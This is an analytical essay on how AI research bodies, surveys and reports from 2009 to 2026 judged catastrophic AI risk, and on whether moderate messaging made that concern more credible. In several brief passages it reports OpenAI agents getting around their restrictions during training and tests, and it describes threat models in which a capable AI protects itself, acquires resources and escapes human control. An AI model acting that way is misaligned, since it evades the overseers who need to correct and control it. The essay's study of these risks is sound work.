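Conitzer and Russell explain why AI researchers had said so little about the distant future. The field had been through several AI winters after promising too much, and other computer scientists were often sceptical of it. Before deep learning took off, even many machine learning researchers avoided the words "artificial intelligence". Researchers learned not to speculate about the distant future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom wrote about it instead.

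If Conitzer and Russell are right, many researchers kept quiet about catastrophic scenarios because speculation of any kind had hurt the field, whatever they thought of the scenarios themselves. They need not have acted in bad faith, but this habit makes the profession's long silence weak evidence that the risk is small. Conitzer and Russell were well placed to observe the habit, but they offer no survey to support their account, and both were already worried about the risk. Their account also fits the 2009 panel less well, because its members did discuss the distant future and mostly expected it to be undramatic.

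The two then set out the case for expecting a loss of control, quoting Alan Turing's 1951 statement that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". They begin with what they call the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that his food did too. People are similarly bad at specifying everything they want, so a very capable machine will probably end up with an objective that differs from theirs. It will also have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, as Russell and colleagues had argued in their 2015 research agenda. People will be unable to stop it if it is more capable than they are.

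Conitzer and Russell attribute this argument to others, but they call machines taking control the "obvious consequence" of making them more capable than humans. This last step is easier to dispute than they suggest, because it assumes that people will build machines that are better than humans in every area and give them the freedom to act.

Recent progress has also complicated the first step. Conitzer and Russell write that five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading AI system with plain English, such as by telling it to choose the response that sounds most like Gandhi. A developer who can do that no longer has to write every human value as a formula, which makes the Midas problem look less hopeless. But they call today's alignment methods "extremely brittle" and doubt that any of them is the right way to proceed.

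Their main claim is that near-term and long-term risks have become connected. One example is a chemistry system that generates highly toxic molecules if someone flips a sign in its objective. A poisoner could do this on purpose and a programmer could do it by accident, so the system illustrates both misuse and the Midas problem. They also question the charge that companies talk about extinction for their own benefit, since it is unclear what a firm gains by saying its technology will end humanity. But they accept that a sense of inevitability can discourage people from responding.

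In the chapter, Conitzer and Russell pose research questions but don't propose a research programme. They ask what would count as "failsafe AI" and what early signs would show that AI systems are escaping human control. They also ask whether anyone can formally verify that a system is safe, or whether this is "hopeless in the age of neural networks". The 2009 panel had wanted more research on verification, but sixteen years later Conitzer and Russell were unsure that it could work on the systems companies were building.

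The chapter on robots contrasts most sharply with the 2016 report. Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter and had also been on the 2009 panel, wrote that there seemed to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to robots with human-level performance "or beyond". The 2016 Stanford panel, chaired by Peter Stone, had thought a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. Stone was also on Rossi's panel.

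### The AAAI survey

AAAI also surveyed its community and received 475 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly at universities and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so each chapter's results come from people with some interest in its subject. Most of the percentages for ethics and safety are exact multiples of 1/160, which suggests that about 160 people, a third of the total, answered that part.

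Those people were most concerned about misinformation (75 percent), privacy (59 percent) and responsibility (49 percent). The published summary does not mention loss of control, so it is unclear whether few people chose it or AAAI did not offer it. About 56 percent thought people working on short-term ethical concerns and those working on long-term risks should coordinate better.

The most quoted result was about AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found that current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously and lack people's structured memory of past events. In the survey, 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the finding to "a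 panel of hundreds", which confuses Rossi's 24 panelists with the survey's respondents.

This result has the same weakness as Etzioni's poll, because the question was not about danger. It was also not about when AGI would arrive, so a researcher who expected AGI within five years, after one more breakthrough, would have given the same answer as one who never expected it. The meaning of "current approaches" was also changing. Companies had already begun to train models to reason at length before answering, and respondents may have disagreed about whether that was a new approach.

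AAAI also asked what researchers should do. In *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, van der Weij reports that 77 percent prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23 percent preferred to pursue AGI directly. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes a smaller group who wanted to halt AGI research until people had methods to fully control such systems. Most respondents opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. The Digital Speaker's *The AI Revolution Needs More Than Just Bigger Models*, a commentary that describes the question more loosely, puts opposition to a halt at 70 percent and says that 82 percent wanted AGI under public control if it emerged.

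Many of those who opposed a halt were probably not dismissing the risk, since people who want the public to control a technology care about its dangers. Some members of the field's own scientific society also openly supported a halt until control was assured, which nobody on the 2009 panel seems to have proposed. AGI was the first topic when members of Rossi's team began a series of video discussions in December 2025, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

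### The Stanford report of 2026

AI100 published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired a panel of 12, which included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). Wooldridge had also been on Rossi's panel, and Norvig had contributed to its chapter on AGI. Sheila McIlraith, who chairs AI100's standing committee, had served on the 2009 panel and signed the extinction statement. Because the groups have so many people in common, agreement between the AAAI and Stanford reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

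The panel answered twelve standing questions, which let it compare its answers with those of 2021, and drew twelve takeaways, listed by Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. About half describe how far the technology has come. More computing power and data drove the main advances, but that approach is running into limits. AI is speeding up science and transforming creative work, mathematics and software development, which people had thought beyond its reach. Unprecedented investment is propping up parts of the US economy, and a few American and Chinese organisations dominate the most advanced work. If the pace holds, the panel expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five. The German press release, idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), adds that people in other fields who consider their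 work immune may soon see it change fundamentally too.

The rest are mostly about harm and government. Cybersecurity has become a major area of AI abuse, where powerful systems might cause real damage. Military AI, once speculative, is now used in active conflicts. People can no longer assume that photographs and recordings are trustworthy. The public has had little say in how companies develop and use AI. Governments agree on little and increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security.

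In the tenth takeaway, the panel wrote that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that older ethical problems also need more attention. It did not name the emerging risks there. Military AI, whose rise the panel described in similar terms, and cyberattacks are likely candidates. The panel separately mentioned people's abuse of AI and the damage that powerful systems might cause, so it may have meant systems acting without anyone's direction, as in the OpenAI incident that summer. But none of the twelve takeaways names loss of control, superintelligence or extinction, or gives a probability for any catastrophe.

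The sentence is still striking coming from this study, whose 2016 panel had used films to illustrate what serious people need not worry about. Ten years later, another panel wrote that some of those worries were coming true. It also placed the new risks beside the existing ethical concerns, whereas many critics in 2023 had asked readers to choose between them.

The takeaways contain few recommendations. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), a page from the institute that administers the study, summarises a Financial Times article about "handoverism". According to the page, the report's writers believe that deploying AI should be a collective choice, not a technological inevitability, and that society has to stay in the loop. Some of the public had started to insist on a say. According to Constantin, US voters had rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the week before. Keeping society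 in the loop would help against a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another, but it would do much less to stop a system that was actively evading its operators.

### Is scaling reaching its limits?

Wooldridge's panel thought that developers were running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the most advanced models cost too much. It expected further progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

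Ten days later METR, the evaluator that had investigated the OpenAI incident, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. An increase from 1 hour to 27 is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This calculation is crude because the tasks changed, but neither figure fits the idea that progress had stalled.

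Wooldridge's panel may still be right, because it was writing about the data and computing power that go into a model, and METR measured the model's performance. If models gain from reasoning for longer, as the panel expected, they can keep improving even when new text is scarce. METR's results are therefore evidence against reading the panel's takeaway as a forecast of slower progress, but not against the takeaway itself. Longer reasoning also uses computing power, so a real shortage of it should eventually raise costs or slow growth.

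Other evidence from 2026 also points to rapid progress. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that scores on one coding test rose from 60 to nearly 100 percent. The test now has little room to measure further improvement, which is one reason evaluators need harder tasks. Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026) describes a research system, built on an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic, that proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing by its third day.

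The panel wrote that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it." A week after publication, Wooldridge gave a talk at Stanford in which he revisited the predictions of 2021 and asked why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go. Their mistake gives readers some reason to doubt the insiders who now think scaling is close to its limits.

### A new argument for the middle

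In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to the 2024 safety report, and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They contrast their view with utopian and dystopian visions of AI, which they say tend to treat it like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

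The 2009 panel had also set aside both extremes, but Narayanan and Kapoor name the assumption the extremes share, that AI is like a new species, and reject it. Some catastrophic scenarios do not depend on that assumption, such as a group using an ordinary, obedient AI system to design a disease.

Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani extended the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day as the Stanford report. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of it automating AI research, but do not assume this will lead to superintelligence. They argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capabilities.

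Electricity shows how this can happen. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor often gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. The economic evidence in the Stanford report fits this pattern so far. Constantin quotes the panel's judgment that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its effects do not show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns.

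In 2009 the AAAI panel was calm because progress was slow and no existing project seemed likely to produce a self-improving system. Kapoor and his co-writers cannot rely on that and don't try to. The moderate position has shifted, since they accept as a serious possibility something the 2009 panel would have considered close to radical. They also ask for institutional reform instead of reassurance, and they call society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience would help with cyberattacks and many other disasters, but humanity cannot recover from extinction, so anyone who takes that risk seriously also needs prevention.

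People who expect faster change doubt that slow adoption will give society enough time. Dario Amodei, who wrote about cleaning robots in 2016 and now runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that November. He proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026), who had just moved to San Francisco, reports that many people there think self-improving AI is only months away, though they may be wrong about the date. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that anyone who claims to list everything AI will do is "reasoning from a bad premise", because AI keeps gaining capabilities that nobody had considered in advance.

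Their case is strongest inside AI companies. A laboratory that uses AI to do AI research does not have to wait for hospitals, courts or factories to reorganise, and it has good reason to adopt its own tools quickly. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to 270, or nearly seven working weeks. A loss of control also does not require wide adoption. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions during training and tests.

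Kapoor and his co-authors have a partial answer. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and AI research involves both. A program can check whether new code runs faster, but not whether a research question deserves a year of computing time. If AI did 80 percent of the work instantly and people still needed as long as before for the other 20 percent, research would go five times as fast, and no improvement in the automated part could speed it up further.

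A fivefold speedup would still be large, because it would fit five years of progress into one. If the human share fell to 5 percent, the limit would rise to twenty times. METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which suggests the human share may keep shrinking. But the gap between these tasks and checkable ones could still be growing if models were improving faster on the checkable ones.

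## Did moderation make concern about AI risk more credible?

Between 2009 and 2026, loss of control went from a subject that AI scientists associated with films to one that governments ask panels to study. One explanation is that researchers and governments accepted the subject because moderate committees they trusted presented it in measured language.

That explanation combines a claim about tone with a claim about the messenger, and either could be true without the other. The best test would be an experiment in which AI researchers and officials read the same warning, in measured or blunt wording, signed by either a scientific society or an advocacy group. Without such an experiment, the evidence has to come from people's accounts of changing their minds, surveys repeated over the years, and experiments on other topics.

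A few people's remarks give some support to the idea that moderation made concern about AI risk more credible. Oren Etzioni became more favourable to safety research when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described it in technical terms. Elon Musk cited the researchers' names on the 2015 letter when he paid for its grants, though he was already worried. The record of governments gives the idea less support. The White House received plenty of measured advice in 2016 and concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy. The Bletchley Park summit took place in 2023, five months after the blunt statement about extinction.

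### What AI researchers told surveyors

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with the 2016 round. The researchers invited people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The first two rounds covered NeurIPS and ICML, and the third added four more venues.

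| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Want society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Number who answered that question | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

(The original paper on the 2016 survey gave 48 percent for safety research, presumably because of rounding.)

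The rise from 49 to 68 percent is too large to be luck. With samples of 167 and 263, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the 19-point rise is roughly four standard errors. Respondents also judged priority "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", and safety research had grown since 2016, so they were asking for an increase from a higher starting point.

Estimates of disaster did not rise in the same way. Respondents had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome stayed at 5 percent. The mean fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. A separate survey of 524 respondents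 in 2019 had a median of 2 percent.

Researchers became more willing to support work on AI risk without becoming more convinced that AI would lead to catastrophe. This was roughly what the moderates had asked of them. Stuart Russell and his colleagues had argued in 2015 that even a small probability of catastrophe was enough to justify the research, and a person can accept that argument without changing their estimate of the probability.

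Grace and colleagues also asked about Russell's King Midas problem, the difficulty of specifying what people really want. In 2023, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and respondents rated it more important and more urgent than they had in 2016. They still did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. And 55 percent thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Measured language ought to work on a profession that respects a technical version of the worry but distrusts the popular one.

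### How far to trust the numbers

Five out of six people invited to the 2023 survey did not take part, and their views may differ from those of the respondents. If 70 percent of respondents wanted more safety research but only 40 percent of everyone else did, the figure for the whole field would be 0.15 × 70 + 0.85 × 40, or about 45 percent. The change between survey rounds is more reliable than the level in any one round, because a bias that stays the same from round to round cancels out.

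Tom Dietterich, a former AAAI president and a member of its 2009 panel, declined to take the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He had read them before he refused, and if many sceptics did the same, the results would lean towards alarm. Grace's team tried to prevent this by paying participants and revealing little about the content in advance. In 2023, 95 percent of participants finished, which means few quit after seeing the questions. Only about 10 percent said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, which also counts against the idea that worried people were overrepresented.

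Dietterich's complaint about wording is stronger. Grace's team asked different groups three versions of a question about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. When the question was about AI advances in general, 47 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance. When it was about people failing to control AI, 51 percent did, even though that is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely. The gap is small enough to be chance, but if respondents held firm probabilities, it should have gone the other way. Grace's team also cites research by other forecasters in which the public's estimates differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked.

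*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, Grace's team had asked respondents what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In that survey, 35 percent chose "somewhat slower" or "much slower", while 39 percent wanted faster progress. The two surveys do not establish a trend, because the 2023 question concerned all AI progress worldwide and did not offer stopping as an answer.

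### Rising capabilities as a rival explanation

AI systems improved enormously over the same years, and that alone could have made people worry. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives this as the reason warnings of doom are reaching the mainstream. People in the industry give the same reason. The 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. One of them, Stephanie Chan, added that the technology had surprised her every few months, however often she revised her predictions.

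Concern rose fastest, though, when researchers revised their expectations least, which is the opposite of what we would expect if capabilities were the whole explanation. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved only from 2061 to 2060, and for 15 of 18 specific tasks, respondents in the later rounds gave later dates than those in 2016. Support for safety research rose by 19 points over the same six years. Between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out, the forecast moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, but support rose by only 2 points.

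So something other than shorter forecasts changed minds between 2016 and 2022. Moderation is a reasonable candidate, because in those years, after the open letter and *Concrete Problems*, safety became a subject on which a student could write an ordinary machine learning paper. Another possible cause is that companies were putting AI into hiring, policing and social media, since the survey defined safety research broadly enough to include work on the resulting harms. Grace's team tested one version of this explanation in 2023 by giving half the respondents an extra example of safety research, about bias, and the answers did not change.

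The surveys also had no questions about why people held their views or whether they had read any committee's report. A researcher who learned about reward hacking from a colleague would look the same in the data as one who had trusted a statement from AAAI.

### Experiments on scientists' messages

Climate scientists have had to choose between alarming and measured language for much longer, and psychologists have tested some of the choices.

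The best-known result in favour of restraint comes from Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They gave 97 students a news article about global warming. All versions began with the same facts, but some ended with devastating consequences and others with ways human ingenuity might solve the problem. Among students who strongly believed that the world is just, the dire ending increased doubt that warming was real, and the hopeful one reduced it. In a second experiment, with 45 people, they primed some participants to think of the world as just, then showed everyone a frightening video. The primed participants came away more sceptical.

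The samples are small and the first effect depends on a subgroup, so the true effect could easily be much smaller than the measured one. The experiment also fits some forms of moderation better than others. The hopeful article told readers that people could do something about the danger, not that the danger was unlikely. *Concrete Problems* did the same for AI by attaching a research task to each danger. The 2009 panel mostly told people that the danger was remote, an approach the experiment does not support.

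In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether a scientist loses credibility by taking sides. They showed each of 1,235 American adults one of six versions of a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from reporting a finding to demanding a particular policy. People found him about equally credible in five versions, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, but less credible when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ detectably between the versions.

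If AI researchers are in a similar position, their committees could have spoken more plainly than they supposed. The exception suggests that endorsing a contested remedy harms credibility more than giving a strong warning. Sam Altman's choice in 2023 to criticise the pause letter and sign the extinction statement fits this pattern. But a scientific society differs from one scientist with a Facebook page, who has no colleagues to answer to. The society speaks for thousands of members, some of whom disagree, and it may have more credibility to lose.

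Committees also tend to admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, tested how admitting uncertainty affects trust. The paper reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants saw figures such as the unemployment rate alone, with a numerical range, or with a remark that the true value was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only a little, and it fell more clearly with the verbal remark than with the range.

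That is mildly encouraging for panels that admit what they do not know, but most of them have expressed their uncertainty in words, which is the less trusted form. No panel has put a range beside the phrase "debated among researchers". The comparison is loose, because nobody can measure the chance of losing control of AI the way statisticians measure unemployment.

All three groups of psychologists also studied students or the general public. The AI committees most needed to convince other researchers and officials, who can check an argument for themselves and have careers at stake. These experiments don't show how machine learning professors react to the word "extinction".

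### The case for uncompromising voices

Roman Yampolskiy thinks politeness towards sceptics is dangerous. In *AI Risk Skepticism* he argues that climate change denial delayed governments' response, that denial of AI risk could likewise keep money from safety research, and that people should therefore call it out. He expects AI to leave less room for error than climate change, and compares a sudden arrival of superintelligence to the world warming by 100 degrees in a week.

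He also describes pressure to stay quiet. After he and a co-author published a paper on deliberately malevolent AI, some senior researchers contacted them, worried about its effect on AI research funding. Outspoken people hope to break this silence. If many researchers are privately worried and each believes that he or she is nearly alone, the first to speak makes it easier for the next. A balanced committee statement cannot easily do this, because it hides who is worried. The AAAI leaders' letter of April 2023, for example, hid the worries of Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman.

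The comparison with climate denial is weaker than this argument about silence, because it only works if there is a scientific consensus for sceptics to deny. Yampolskiy sees one "in the AI Safety community, and beyond it", but people tend to join that community because they are already worried. He replies that most AI researchers are the wrong experts, just as a specialist in cement may know little about where to put emergency exits. That is a fair point, but his consensus is still among people who selected themselves. He also concedes that the evidence about future superintelligence is weaker than the evidence about existing systems.

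Calling people deniers may also be a poor way to win them over. Yampolskiy himself quotes Seth Baum, another writer on AI risk, who thinks people accept threatening information more readily after something has boosted their self-worth. If Baum is right, a letter that begins with the field's achievements, as the 2015 letter did, should persuade AI researchers better than an accusation.

Experiments support a different benefit of radicals. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, reports two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, which was sometimes radical. The description of the moderate group never changed, but people supported that group more when the other used radical tactics, because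 the moderate group looked less extreme by comparison.

In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical tactics such as destroying property increased support for the moderate group, but a radical agenda alone did not. The best-known uncompromising voices on AI, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, make extreme demands but use ordinary tactics like writing books and signing letters. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that they helped the moderates. The experiments also measured support for a group, not whether a subject had become respectable. Even if the effect did carry over to AI, the radicals would still need moderates, since the extra support goes to the moderate group.

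The warnings of 2023 are a rough test of how blunt language affected AI researchers. Grace's team ran their third survey that October, months after both open letters. Estimates of an extremely bad outcome had fallen since 2022, and support for safety research had hardly changed. The letters did not frighten the profession into agreement, but there was no sign of a backlash against safety research either.

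### A Harvard audience in 2026

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, which has the very immoderate title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and put counterarguments to him, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

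About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys, which asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similar disaster if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer was 40 to 60 percent beforehand and 60 to 80 percent afterwards, but this overstates the change. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

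The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine raised them and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, but warn that two people are very weak evidence.

The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk on extinction risk. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In polls using the same sentence, 70 percent of American voters agreed in July 2023 and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and they may include people whom the talk put off. Soares also co-wrote the paper, and people who have just heard him argue for an hour may feel some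 pressure to agree with him, even anonymously.

The event shows that blunt talk about extinction does not always repel interested people, at least for the rest of that evening. It cannot show that blunt talk works better than measured talk, because nobody gave a measured talk to a similar audience.

### Tone and messenger

The evidence that measured language made concern about AI risk more credible is moderate at best for AI researchers and weak for everyone else. It rests mainly on the rise in support for safety research between 2016 and 2022, which shorter forecasts for advanced AI do not explain, and on a few people such as Etzioni who responded to the technical version of the argument after dismissing the dramatic one. The evidence that uncompromising voices persuaded researchers is even weaker. They may have done better with the public, since most American voters agreed with a one-sentence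 statement about extinction two months after it was published.

Who gave the warnings probably mattered more than how moderate they were. Yudkowsky gave blunt warnings in 2009 and expected senior researchers to ignore him. In 2023 the warnings were just as blunt, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those giving them, and governments listened. Better AI systems explain part of the difference, because they worried both the scientists and the ministers.

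Moderation may still deserve some credit for the standing of people who later warned about AI risk. Hinton and Bengio had both signed the mild letter of 2015. Paul Christiano, who helped write *Concrete Problems* in 2016, warned in September 2026 of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). A respectable research field gave people like these somewhere to work on the problem and a reputation that made their warnings more credible. But Christiano was already worried when he helped write the paper, so his case is better evidence that moderation gave worried people a career than that it made anyone worry.

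## Did moderation delay attention to catastrophic scenarios?

Moderation may have helped create a field for researchers worried about catastrophic scenarios, but they waited a long time for it. In 2009 members of the AAAI panel wanted scientists to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. By 2026 people who build the most capable AI systems were writing that one of those outcomes could be close. Moderation delayed researchers and funders only if they would have acted sooner without it, and other things also held them back.

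### The 2009 judgments, item by item

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, shows much of the change. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. According to Bart Selman, such warnings came from outside the field in 2009. The table compares six subjects from Horvitz and Selman's interim report with the position in 2026.

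| Subject | The panel in 2009 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven malware | Knew of no case, but advised research before any appeared | Dawn Song of Meta writes in *Pacing the Frontier* that AI agents can find and exploit flaws in real software |
| Privacy inference | Wanted more research on protecting personal information | The International AI Safety Report (February) leaves privacy to other assessments; it was a leading worry in AAAI's 2025 survey |
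| Machines that show emotion | Wanted research on how people respond | A California law on companion chatbots took effect in January |
| Handing over control | Wanted machines that explain themselves to the person taking over | Rosenbacke and colleagues (October) warn that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time" |
| Intelligence explosion | "Overall skepticism" | Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research |
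| Loss of control | "Overall skepticism" about large-scale loss | The UN panel's co-chair says the three conditions for it occurred together at OpenAI |

The panel's near-term warnings were early, and most have held up. The panel correctly warned about the danger of malware but only partly predicted how it would work. It expected software that studies its victims, whereas Song's evidence comes from CyberGym and ExploitGym, tests in which AI agents look for weaknesses in programs.

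Of the panel's warnings, the one about handing over control has proved the most accurate. In 2026, OpenAI's engineers at first did not understand what their own agents were doing, which is close to the situation the panel had worried about.

The evidence on privacy and emotional machines is thinner. California's law shows that legislators took companion chatbots seriously, but it doesn't show how much harm the chatbots do.

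The scenarios that the panel doubted are now also current concerns. In a personal comment on the July statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". But neither scenario has happened on a large scale. The employees wrote about something that could happen soon, and people stopped the agents at OpenAI.

### What hindsight can prove

A low estimate of an event's probability can be reasonable even if the event happens. Someone who correctly gives each of twenty events a 5 percent chance should expect one of them to happen.

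The outcome is still evidence about who was the better judge. Suppose the panel had put the chance that AI companies would be worried about an intelligence explosion by 2026 at 4 percent, and a critic had put it at 20 percent. Since the companies were worried by then, the outcome favours the critic by five to one. A reader who used to think the panel three times as likely as the critic to be the better judge should now favour the critic, but only by five to three. These numbers are invented because the panel never published any, and a forecast of "low likelihood" is too vague to score.

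The main reason members gave in public, that no project could lead to a self-improving system, was true in 2009. Their earliest estimate for human-level AI was 20 years, or 2029, so the alarm of 2026 is close to the early end of the panel's range. Horvitz and Selman left that range out of their report. A funder who had seen it might have thought it was already time to start.

The panel's low estimate of the risk is easier to defend than its advice to reassure the public, because a small research programme would have been an inexpensive precaution even for people who expected never to need it.

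### From argument to funding

| Step | Date | Years since the step above |
|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good publishes the idea of an intelligence explosion | 1965 | |
| Stephen Omohundro argues that capable AI systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources | 2008 | 43 |
| AAAI's panel reviews the intelligence explosion and loss of control | 2009 | 1 |
| The Future of Life Institute selects 37 research teams for grants | July 2015 | 6 |
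| A Stanford panel writes that risks once seen as science fiction "are now emerging" | November 2026 | 11 |

(The last date depends on what counts. The Stanford panel did not name the emerging risks, and the UN panel had published its brief on loss of control by October.)

The first grant programme came fifty years after Good's article, and forty-four of those years had passed before the AAAI panel made any statement. The panel could therefore have delayed the programme by at most six years, and the delay could have been that long only if someone would otherwise have funded a programme immediately.

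Work on AI safety moved quickly once funding was offered. CSER (2015) announced Elon Musk's $10 million on 15 January, four days after the institute released its open letter. By 1 July the institute had chosen its teams for what Kumar called a "first-of-its-kind" programme. The nearly 300 applications don't prove that hundreds of people had already wanted to work on AI safety, since academics apply for most kinds of funding. But by 2015, at least, a lack of willing researchers was not the main obstacle.

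A little work on the risk from superintelligence was already under way in 2014. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates total spending that year at $1.75 million, almost all of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The figure covers only organisations that explicitly worked on this risk, and leaves out computer scientists who studied verification for other reasons.

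The same article mentions that even in early 2017, the organisations worried about catastrophic scenarios did little outreach because they were "stepping carefully" to avoid framing the issue badly. This moderation had nothing to do with sceptics, so if caution delayed attention to those scenarios, some of that caution came from the worried organisations themselves.

Vernor Vinge expected the singularity to attract attention without much effort. In his commentary in Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), he contrasted it with climate change and wrote that "no one need cry in the wilderness for help on this". Attention did eventually come, but in 2014 the people working on the issue were still mostly at two small institutes.

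### Shares of papers and money

| Year | Safety papers as a share of three main conferences | Estimated funding for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | | $1.75 million |
| 2016 | | $6.6 million |
| 2019 | 0.3% | |
| 2021 | 0.7% | |
| 2022 | 1.0% | |
| 2023 | 1.5% | |
| 2024 | 4.2% | $111 million to $216 million |
| 2025 | 6.1% | about $570 million |
| 2026 | 8.3% (two conferences) | about $1.85 billion expected |

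The shares come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an online analysis of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026, except NeurIPS 2026. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract. The analysis found 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026. Safety is hard to separate from related subjects such as fairness or truthfulness, and the analysis does not cover preprints and blog posts, where much of the work on extreme risks appears.

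The share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled. Much of the work in the 2024 papers must have begun in 2023, just after ChatGPT came out and while the extinction warnings were in the news. Researchers now had powerful language models to study, and prominent colleagues were telling them to worry. The count cannot show how much each of these influences contributed to the rise.

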